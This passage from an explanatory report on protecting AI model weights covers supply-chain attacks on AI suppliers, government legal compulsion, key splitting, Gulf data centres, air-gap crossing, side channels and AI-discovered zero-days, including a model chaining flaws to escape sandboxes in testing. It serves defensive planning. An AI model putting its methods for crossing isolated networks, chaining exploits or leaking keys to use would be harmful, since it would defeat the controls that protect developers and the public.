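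Logs help investigators find an intruder and reconstruct what happened, provided the intruder cannot rewrite them. At SL4, the organisation can prevent rewriting by sending the logs to a separate network through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. How long the organisation keeps the logs also matters. The SolarWinds hackers were inside for about 15 months before they were discovered, so a victim that deleted its logs after 12 months would have lost the record of how they got in.

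A compromise assessment is a search for an intruder that is made without waiting for an alarm. RAND asks for frequent assessments at SL3 and continuous ones at SL4 on every device with access. SL3 also includes comparison with a clean reference copy, which RAND calls a "gold image", and routine sweeps of the building for unauthorised devices, for example monthly.

These searches depend partly on knowing what to look for, but a small oddity can reveal an intrusion. The security company FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation in December 2020 while investigating its own breach. Its staff had noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

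### Attacks on AI developers' suppliers in 2025 and 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models from many companies. In May 2026 the company behind it accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key (Martin, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026).

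In October an attacker used that key to obtain a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories, then released a version that stole users' credentials and installed a backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The malicious version was on the main public index of Python packages for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Less than five hours after uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

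Revoking the key in May would have closed this route. Automatic rotation would have closed it too, because a key with a 90-day life would have expired by the end of August. A rule requiring two approvals might not have helped, because the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them (Arghire, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). Build provenance might also have failed, because the attacker had taken over the project's own release process.

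Customers could have protected themselves by waiting a day before installing a new release. But waiting delays urgent fixes, and it works only if someone else finds the problem quickly. In 2018, malicious code in a dependency of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, went unnoticed for nearly two months and was downloaded 8 million times.

Another attack in October 2026 affected Tensorlake, whose software helps developers build AI applications. Version 0.5.144 of its package contained Shai-Hulud, a worm that collects credentials and can publish further infected packages, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). An allowlist that named exact versions would have kept the new release out until somebody reviewed it. Short-lived publishing credentials would have given the worm fewer ways to spread.

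In early November, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, which provide services to software developers, disclosed that they had been hacked. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) describes a wave of attacks in which hackers steal access tokens for AI services and run models at the victims' expense. Tokens that expire quickly would limit the damage. A stolen token normally lets a thief use a model but not copy its weights.

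In November 2025, an intruder broke into Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed use of the website for OpenAI's developer platform, and stole the names, email addresses and other details of some of the platform's users. The intruder did not enter OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. It could have reduced the harm by giving Mixpanel less personal data.

The public accounts of these attacks describe the theft of credentials and customer details, not weights. They are also weak evidence that the attackers were patient. The LiteLLM attacker may have found the key only days before using it, and succeeded because the company had left it valid for five months.

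However, states are attacking open-source software. Amazon has linked a surge in these attacks to a North Korean group, as Udinmwen reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (2026). Generative AI is helping the hackers disguise malware inside packages that millions of developers use every week. Reviewers who expect malicious code to look clumsy will probably miss more of it.

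### How much a good record proves

Vetting judges a person or a supplier by their record, and a patient attacker has time to build a good one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. The odds that an applicant is a plant, after passing a check, equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

chance that a plant passes ÷ chance that an honest applicant passes

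Suppose there is one plant for every 1,000 honest applicants, and 90% of honest applicants pass. If a careless plant has a 10% chance of passing, the ratio of the plant's pass rate to the honest rate is 1/9, and a pass lowers the odds that an applicant is a plant from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 9,000. If a well-prepared plant also has a 90% chance, the ratio is 1 and the company learns nothing from a pass. If training raises the plant's chance to 99%, a pass slightly raises the odds that the applicant is a plant.

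The same reasoning applies to a software contributor with years of useful work or a supplier with a long list of satisfied customers. Vetting still removes careless attackers, who are probably more common, and it forces the others to spend years doing honest work, during which an agent may make a mistake or change sides. But a company gains little by demanding longer and longer records from people who can wait.

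Controls that don't depend on a track record hold up better. The second encryptor works regardless of how trustworthy the first supplier seemed. Thiergart and colleagues also keep the whole SL5 network disconnected from the outside world, so a backdoor planted years earlier has no ordinary connection for receiving commands or sending out the weights. To get the weights out, the attacker would also need a person inside, physical access, or a technique for crossing the air gap.

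## Which controls answer a government that can use the law?

An air gap makes it hard for an outsider to get weights out of a building, but a government with authority over the company can order the staff to bring them out. An executive signs the request, two custodians approve it, an engineer makes the copy, and the guard lets the drive through because the paperwork is in order.

Controls against intruders and insiders mostly fail when a government can legally order a company to provide access. Monitoring flags activity that doesn't match an approved use, but the company has approved this access. A two-person rule stops someone from acting alone, but the order binds both people. The logs are accurate, but the staff who read them may be under the same order and forbidden to talk about it. RAND calls this attack vector "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of the executives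 know about the access and cooperate, sometimes for money and sometimes with a court's authorisation, as with the FBI's Carnivore wiretaps.

A legal order can't make people hand over what they don't have, so the main defence is to make sure that anyone a hostile government can reach lacks something the government needs, such as the decryption key. This works best against laws that require people to disclose what they hold, and less well against laws that require a company to keep or build the ability to disclose.

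### Who receives the order

| Recipient | What it could hand over | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the keys and the help of its staff | Keys or approvals outside that government's reach |
| Cloud or data-centre host | Stored files, the machines, and perhaps the memory of running machines | Encryption with keys that the host never holds |
| Supplier | Reports of unfixed flaws, or a signed update with a backdoor | Protective layers from suppliers in different countries |
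| Employee | Passwords, and whatever that person can reach | Narrow access, and a second approver in another country |

The developer can hand over the most, but it also has lawyers who can challenge the order in court. If the order goes to anyone else, the developer may never hear of it. For example, a host might copy a disk during routine maintenance, or a supplier might send the same update to every customer. An employee can reach less than the company can but is probably the easiest to pressure, since she may have to face the threat of detention on her own.

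### What US, British and Chinese law allows

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 came out of a dispute with Microsoft over emails stored in Ireland. US courts could already issue warrants for the contents of communications if there was probable cause that they contained evidence of a crime, but it was unclear whether a warrant covered data stored abroad. Congress changed the law when the Supreme Court was about to decide the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

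Providers of communication and remote computing services now have to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is. Civic Source's copy of *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, last updated in March 2026, still has this wording. The Act doesn't define the phrase, as Georgetown Law points out, so courts have to decide how much control is enough.

If a developer rents storage from a US cloud company, the weights are a customer's data, and the provision could plausibly cover them even on a server abroad. The provision fits badly if the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, because they are then not information about a customer. Prosecutors could still try an ordinary search warrant or subpoena. The Act serves criminal investigations and doesn't give intelligence agencies a general right to a company's model. The provision also doesn't require anyone to build a way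 to decrypt data.

British law can impose that duty. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a postal or telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which orders it to keep the ability to help with warrants. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. A notice can require the operator to remove encryption it applied itself, and can cover companies and actions outside the UK. These rules were in force in August 2026. It is unclear how far they apply to AI developers, which may or may not count as telecommunications operators.

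The best-known notice went to Apple. Apple's Advanced Data Protection encrypts iCloud accounts with keys that stay on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the contents even when it receives a lawful request. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 after receiving the notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). Officials refused for almost two years to admit that the notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026.

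The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The tribunal dismissed an earlier claim by Apple because circumstances had changed. Apple began its current claim in July 2026 and expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users outside the UK could still turn the feature on in late November.

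The secrecy of the demand matters as much as the demand itself. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, which says Apple asked Britain for permission to discuss the matter with the US government. According to the letter, Britain let Apple brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but forbade it to give Congress further detail. A US developer that received a similar notice about its weights might be unable to ask Congress for help.

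Diplomatic pressure may have helped Apple for a while. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Within weeks, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.

China's law is broader. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 16 lets officers with the right documents enter restricted places and examine or take files. Article 17 lets them requisition buildings and communications equipment, and install their own equipment, if they later return what they took and pay for it. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

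The same law requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights, and Article 27 lets people report or sue over abuses, but the law gives nobody an explicit right to refuse. Tanner (2017) called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) warned in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) that the law may force Chinese nationals who work for US firms in China to help the intelligence services.

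Separate Chinese rules issued in 2021 require suppliers to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a two-day reporting duty as current law. The NCSC says that companies must not share a flaw overseas until the authorities have assessed it, and that the authorities may be able to exploit it in the meantime.

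Suppose a vendor reports a flaw to officials on day two and releases a fix on day 60. Officials then know about the flaw for 58 days before customers can install the fix. A foreign AI developer that uses the product would receive no order to contest. Its best protection is a second layer of security from an unrelated supplier in a different country.

### Where the weights are and who owns the company

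Keeping weights out of a country stops its police from seizing the machines that store them, but not its courts from ordering a company with an office there to produce data held elsewhere. Both the CLOUD Act and the British notices allow for this.

The location of the weights is still worth controlling, because a government can seize hardware without the developer's cooperation. Thiergart and colleagues keep each Weight Enclave inside a single facility, so only one country's police can reach its machines. Their draft allows larger transfers between enclaves only on encrypted physical media. If the enclaves are in different countries, a courier has to take the drive through customs, so the key should travel separately.

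A parent company can usually instruct its subsidiaries, so a government with power over the parent can often reach the whole group's data. A European provider's US subsidiary can also receive an order for its parent's data if the subsidiary has possession, custody or control of that data (Global Data Review, 2019). A developer can limit this second risk by giving a foreign sales office no login, no keys and no contractual right to demand the weights.

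Moving data or headquarters out of one government's reach tends to put them within another's. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a law review article, argues that companies can shelter data from the exclusive reach of US law by changing how their cloud services are managed. It predicts that other countries' access rules will matter more as a result. A developer choosing a jurisdiction should therefore consider which government it trusts most and how that government might change.

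### Who holds the keys

Encryption lets a company store a file in one country and the key in another. If a government orders the host to hand over the file, a host that has never held the key can comply fully but can only provide the encrypted version, which is useless without the key.

The developer can also split the key between countries. In a threshold scheme, any *k* of *n* shares recover the key, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a simple method in 1979. For a scheme where two shares are enough, choose a straight line whose height at zero is the secret:

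*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*

Here *s* is the secret and *a* is a random number. Each holder gets the height of the line at a different point. If *s* is 7 and *a* is 3, the heights at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Someone with the first two shares sees that the line rises by 3 each step, and subtracts 3 from 10 to get 7. Someone with only the first share cannot tell which of the many lines through that point is the right one. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with one share.

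With one share in each of three countries, the choice of *k* decides how many governments must act to obtain the key, and how many could block the developer from using it:

| Shares needed | Governments needed to obtain the key | Governments needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring all three shares gives the best protection against theft, but any one government could then lock the developer out of its own model. Requiring two of the three seems a reasonable compromise, unless two of the governments are close allies that would help each other.

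The split also fails if all the holders answer to the same parent company, because a court with power over that company could order it to collect the shares from its foreign offices. To resist this, the holders need to be legally independent, with contracts that let them refuse instructions the company gives under compulsion. Few companies would be comfortable giving outsiders a veto over their most valuable asset. Splitting also protects only stored copies, since the weights must be decrypted on some machine whenever the model is serving customers.

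Apple's feature goes further because Apple never has the keys. An AI developer could attempt something similar by having each chip generate its own key and never release it. The developer could then truthfully tell a court that it has no key to hand over.

But Apple doesn't need to read its customers' files, whereas a developer has to run, repair and back up its model. If every copy depends on keys inside chips, a few hardware failures could destroy the model. If the developer keeps a backup under an ordinary key, a government can demand that key. The developer may also be able to approve new software for the chips, and a court might then order it to approve a program that exports the weights.

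Under British law, a telecommunications operator cannot always excuse itself from helping with a warrant by saying that decryption is impossible. Operators normally have to take only reasonably practicable steps to help. For an operator under a capability notice, those steps include everything that would have been practicable if it had obeyed the notice, according to the text reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. So an operator that destroys its key after receiving a notice to keep it cannot use the missing key as an excuse. An operator that never had the key is in a stronger position, though a minister could order it to change its system after considering whether the change is feasible and what it would cost.

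Apple seems to have complied by withdrawing the feature from the country. A developer could also stop offering its model in a country, though it would lose that market. This protects the weights only if the government has no other leverage over the developer, such as through local servers or staff.

### Staff travel and investors

The travel notices that Thiergart and colleagues require from staff in sensitive jobs are useful only if the company acts on them. It can suspend the traveller's permissions, lend her a laptop with no stored credentials, and reject any approval that comes from abroad. An official who detains her can then learn what she knows but can't use her access. People who hold key shares need an extra rule, because if two of the three holders attend the same overseas conference, one government could obtain the whole key.

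Travel rules don't protect an employee whose relatives live under the government in question. RAND cites reports that China has threatened and coerced exiles around the world, and an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Limiting what any one person can do is better than excluding everyone with foreign relatives, which would be unfair, often unlawful, and harmful to a developer that hires internationally. The limits also help a threatened employee, who can truthfully say that she can't get the weights alone.

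A government can also gain influence over a company by investing in it. RAND describes "organizational leverage" attacks, in which an investment or grant looks innocent at first and later becomes a way to force access. For instance, an investor might promote a partnership that involves running another institution's software on the unsuspecting company's systems. As an example of the general method, RAND cites a US Justice Department accusation that Huawei used legitimate business with American companies to steal trade secrets.

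The first control is to find out who ultimately owns an investing fund, since a state can invest through several layers of companies. The developer can then sell shares that don't come with board seats, technical briefings or a right to approve suppliers. The security team should also be able to veto a partnership, whoever proposes it. These measures are less useful once the developer depends on an investor for funding, because an investor who can refuse to pay for next year's chips has leverage even without a vote. Spreading the funding among several unrelated investors therefore probably gives more protection than any contract clause.

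### An example: weights abroad, keys at home

Suppose a US developer rents machines from a foreign company in that company's own country. The developer stores the weights there in encrypted form and keeps the keys in the United States. Several governments can now issue useful orders:

| Government | Whom it can order | What it could get |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer | The keys, and any copy the developer can reach |
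| Host country | The operator and its local staff | The encrypted files, the machines, and whatever the operator can read while the model runs |
| Country of a chip supplier | The supplier | Flaw reports, or a signed update that weakens the chips |

If the machines only store the encrypted weights, keeping the decryption keys in the home country works well, because the host government cannot read the weights even if it copies the whole disk.

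The weights are harder to protect when the model runs, because the developer has to send a key to the machines. On ordinary servers, an operator with full administrative control can read the decrypted weights from memory. The host government can order the operator to do so, and the developer may not notice. Keeping the key at home therefore protects the weights only until the model is run. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted so that the machine's owner and operator can't read them. A lawful order to the operator would then produce only encrypted data.

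If the government seizes the machines, its engineers can open them and attack the chips directly. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of today's commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the parts of the chip where data is unencrypted.

The developer can also make the keys expire. If the machines need a new permission from the United States every ten minutes and erase their memory when it doesn't arrive, the developer can cut off a seized data centre within ten minutes. However, an eleven-minute network fault would also shut the service down. The protection also depends on the machines still erasing their memory after someone else has taken control of them.

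A secret order is worse than an open seizure because the developer doesn't know to stop sending permissions. Under powers like those in China's Article 17, officers could install equipment in the building and wait. The developer could station its own guards and inspectors there, but they would be subject to the same law. The safest choice is to keep the most capable model at home and send only weaker ones abroad.

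None of these measures keeps the weights from the US government, which can order the developer to produce a copy from within the United States. Hosting the weights abroad only adds a second government that might obtain them.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made this a practical problem. In 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with the United States to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia AI chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the United States went further in July 2026, letting the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, and US firms operating in the UAE, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

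Supporters point to sales for American companies and to the UAE's value as an ally against Iran. The Commerce Department also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Critics worry about who else will use the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the government was giving G42 free access despite reported concerns about technology reaching China. She also said the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial. The UAE is the only country in its new export-control group that does not belong to the multilateral control regimes.

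In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have directly controlled the export of some model weights and set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, including the export classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

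The replacement rule concentrates on computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying US-owned buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely.

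These conditions may make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips abroad, but they do little to stop a host government that wants the weights on those chips. The UAE could order a local operator to copy a disk without any new chip sale or Chinese customer being involved. If Microsoft runs the building, the UAE can give orders to its local staff and seize its machines, but Microsoft's head office can refuse to send keys. If G42 runs the building, its head office is also under Emirati law.

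Supporters could reasonably reply that the UAE would lose its chip supply if anyone caught it stealing weights. That is a strong deterrent while the country depends on American chips. It is weaker if a single model is valuable enough to justify losing that supply, and it doesn't help if nobody detects the theft. Developers that want the Gulf's computing power could use it for weaker models, or keep the keys in their home country and insist on an operator whose parent company is based there.

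### When the attacker is the developer's own government

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly. It warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. The home government has power over the parent company, its executives, staff and their families, and usually over the main data centre. It can also pass a new law if existing ones are too narrow.

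Keeping the keys at home was the main defence in the foreign example, but here it puts them within the home government's legal reach. Storing key shares abroad can slow the government down, but a court can jail executives who refuse to request them. A developer also has less freedom to refuse if it relies on the state for security clearances or protection from foreign spies.

In 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic in a dispute that was not about weight theft. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

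Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

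The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Nobody was trying to steal weights, but the argument matters for weight security because a government with that worry might want its own copy of a model on its own machines, where the developer could not change it or switch it off. The government could get that copy without a court order by making it a condition of doing business, and the developer's controls would record the handover as an approved transfer.

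People disagree about whether a developer should be able to resist its own state. One view is that elected governments and judges should make the final decisions about a technology this powerful. The British government made this argument about Apple, saying that such decisions do not belong "in the boardrooms of technology companies". A company that no court can compel is accountable mainly to its owners, and a state may need access to investigate a crime, test a dangerous model or stop a reckless developer.

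The opposing view is that a state with a secret copy of a very capable model could use it for surveillance or repression, without the developer's restrictions or voters' knowledge. Courts and legislatures cannot check an order they don't know about. Even a well-meaning government might fail to keep its copy safe. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

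Both sides have reason to oppose secret, informal access. A sensible aim is to stop any official or executive from quietly taking the weights, while allowing a court to order access openly. The developer could require approval from its board and its outside lawyers before any copy leaves, and record each copy in a log that an independent body can read. The government would have to name the law it is using, and the developer would have time to appeal.

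The Apple ruling gives this approach some support, since the judges rejected the government's claim that merely confirming the notice would damage national security. Such a procedure would not stop a government that ignores its own courts, but more people would see that the government was taking the weights, and some of them might refuse to take part.

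## Which controls answer technical skill and physical intrusion?

An attacker with neither staff access nor a court order can still find a flaw in the software or break into the building. Each method often makes the other easier. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip can give a remote hacker full control of a machine, so a burglar only has to plug it in. A hacker who takes over the electronic locks can let a burglar into the building.

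Patching alone can't stop an attacker who has zero-days. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, whom RAND cites, found in 2017 that the median zero-day stayed hidden from outsiders for five years after an exploit developer discovered it. A defender can expose less software and make sure that one flaw isn't enough to reach the weights.

### Giving a skilled attacker less to attack

An organisation's attack surface is everything an attacker could reach and exploit, such as programs, network connections and USB ports. Reducing it is the main theme of RAND's SL3. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". On this view, a company should assume that any exposed program has a flaw, even if nobody has found it yet.

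At SL3, the restricted functions through which researchers use the weights also contain as little outside code as possible. SL4 applies the same idea to staff computers with sensitive access, replacing them with stripped-down machines such as Chromebooks, which are also easier to monitor because less happens on them. RAND wants the critical attack surface at SL4 to be small enough for people to review all of it, often by hand, and says that this reduces productivity far more than SL3 does.

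For SL4, RAND also specifies a simple device at the boundary between the machines that hold the weights and everything else. The device passes on requests to use the model, or to train it if necessary, and can't run other code. An ordinary computer can run any program, so an attacker who finds a flaw in how it reads messages may be able to make it run the attacker's own code. The device could be a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the owner can configure after buying it. An attacker couldn't reconfigure a chip with permanent circuits, but correcting a mistake in one would mean making a new chip.

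Engineers normally test a chip on a sample of inputs, because a device that reads 64 bits at a time has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design follows its specification for every input, which is easier for simple devices. RAND calls for it at SL5 for the hardware most critical to the weights. The proof can't show that the specification was right or that the factory built what the engineers designed. It also assumes that the circuits work normally, and an attacker who reaches the chip may be able to disrupt them by firing a laser at a transistor.

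### Isolated networks

Disconnecting a network also reduces its attack surface. SL4 keeps the weights on physically separate machines with a few managed connections to the outside. SL5 keeps them on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. For those copies, RAND proposed a tamper-proof device that would store the weights and run the model but have no way to output the weights. RAND expected this device to shrink the attack surface much more than its other solutions would, but knew of no working example in 2024.

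Skilled attackers have crossed air gaps many times. RAND cites a report in which the security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. ESET suspected state involvement in all of them. Almost half could exploit a software flaw to run automatically when someone plugged in the device. An attacker might also disrupt an important service, hoping a technician will connect outside equipment to repair it. SL5 therefore forbids such connections even while the service is down.

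Isolated networks also leak by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended communications happened about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for them. If that figure describes a single network, malware inside it would have a chance to contact the outside almost every day. SL4 includes the same kind of test. The security team installs software on the protected machines that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet, so that the team can find openings before an attacker does.

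Malware can also create its own connection out of an isolated computer. Researchers have sent data as ultrasound from the internal speakers and as radio waves from a disk cable. At SL5, the organisation physically removes or disables speakers, cameras and antennas, because malware could turn them back on if they were only switched off in software.

### Independent layers and shared flaws

RAND defines an independent security layer as one that should remain secure even if all the others fail completely. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer separately. If they breach any one layer, the whole system fails the test, even if the remaining layers would have stopped a real thief.

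The numbers rise because stronger attackers have more zero-days. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different problem from an attacker with two. Monitoring software and a modest second line of defence may stop the attacker with two, but the attacker with 50 can probably break both.

Adding layers works much better when each one is also hard to break. In a made-up example, each zero-day has a 3% chance of opening any given layer, so an attacker with two zero-days has about a 6% chance of opening that layer and an attacker with 50 has a 78% chance. Against two independent layers, the weaker attacker gets through both 0.35% of the time and the stronger one 61% of the time. Even eight layers let the stronger attacker through 14% of the time. But if the company uses four layers and shrinks the attack surface until each zero-day has only a 0.3% chance per layer, the stronger attacker's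 chance of getting through all four falls to 0.04%.

These calculations assume that the layers fail independently. Suppose each layer has a 0.2 probability of falling. Four independent layers all fall with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, and eight with probability of about 0.0000026. Now add a 5% chance of a shared flaw that opens every layer at once. With *n* layers, the attacker's total chance of success is:

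0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*n*

| Layers | If all are independent | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 0.00026% | 5.0% |

Adding layers never brings the total below 5%. Going from four layers to eight barely changes it, but keeping four and halving the chance of a shared flaw reduces it to 2.7%.

Emergency access is a likely source of flaws shared between layers of defence. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many defences, certain people in legal or technical departments may have access to all the relevant encryption keys. A thief who tricks one of them gets past several layers at once. SL5 removes emergency access, so losing a key means losing the data forever. Layers can also share a login service, an administrator or a brand of processor.

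Thiergart and colleagues require paired encryptors to come from different suppliers to try to avoid a shared flaw. The US government guidance they reproduce warns that this diversity also adds complexity, which can lead to configuration mistakes. Testing each layer separately, as RAND recommends, could miss a shared flaw, so testers who break one layer with an administrator's password should try the same password on the others.

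### What AI-found flaws change

When RAND set these numbers in 2024, finding a zero-day generally took a rare expert or a lot of money. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find, overnight, a way to run code on somebody else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

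Searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. The $1 million budget of an OC3 criminal gang would pay for 50 such searches. Many findings would be useless for stealing weights, but a gang with a similar model could plausibly collect as many zero-days as RAND expected only states to have, and SL3's two layers would then be too few.

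The model also gives defenders less reason to treat software barriers as independent. In one test it combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a program, and the operating system's. A defender might have counted these as two layers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that this ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks was among Anthropic's greatest concerns. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks saw the model turn several minor flaws into a serious attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). An attacker could therefore get through a layer using flaws that its owner thought too minor to fix.

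Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. It found the model's practical advantage in discovering flaws less clear, because earlier models were already good at this and discoveries surged at the same time as spending. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs, Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. This result is encouraging for attack-surface reduction, since it suggests that repeated checking can leave few flaws in a small body of code.

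There is less evidence about well-defended targets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Quinn, covering the tests for the news site DIGIT, reported that the tests could not establish whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI notes that the version released in April completed one of the institute's hardest simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had completed it before. Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5, was modestly better. A company designing its layers of security now should expect them to face much stronger models.

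Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. But when Carlini and colleagues published their results, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. While that backlog lasts, another software layer adds less protection than it did in 2024, especially since an attacker can use one model to search every layer's code for flaws. Some layers should therefore be physical, such as alert guards and the removal of cables that could carry data out, because a software flaw can't bypass them.

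### Keeping intruders away from the machines

At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines passes through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints, and guards search the premises frequently, such as every hour. SL5 adds several armed guards at all times. Thiergart and colleagues suggest fences and building checks around each Red Zone and require motion sensors inside it. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.

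Guards' response times matter because walls and doors only delay a burglar. If cutting through a wall takes three minutes and the guards need five to arrive, the burglar has two minutes alone with the machines, which is long enough to plug in a cable. The double-door vestibules at Red Zone entrances have sensors that detect a second person, and a borrowed badge alone won't open the doors.

Electronic locks can also share flaws. Researchers at the security company F-Secure exploited a flaw in a hotel lock system to copy its master keys. If one network runs the locks, cameras and alarms, a hacker who controls it may defeat all three, so they count as one layer. Guards can provide a separate check by keeping a paper record of visitors, which the hacker can't edit.

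SL4 bans phones and other personal devices near the protected machines. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad showed in 2023 that software can often work out a typed password from a phone recording of the keystrokes. Malware on an employee's phone could steal a password this way without the employee doing anything wrong. The ban also removes a possible receiver for ultrasound signals, though guards may miss a small device.

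An eavesdropper can also sometimes reconstruct what a computer is processing from its radio signals or changes in its power use. RAND cites an experiment in which Genkin and colleagues used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. Many experts think the weights are too large to steal this way, but a thief could steal the key and use it to decrypt an encrypted copy of the weights. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in about four minutes, while a terabyte would take about 250,000 years.

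SL4 keeps the machines away from windows, untrusted devices and thin walls shared with untrusted spaces. Thiergart and colleagues go further and enclose the whole room in shielding that blocks radio signals. They also filter the room's power supply and put the machines that process the weights in shielded racks. Network cables carrying traffic from a Weight Enclave out of the Red Zone run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted.

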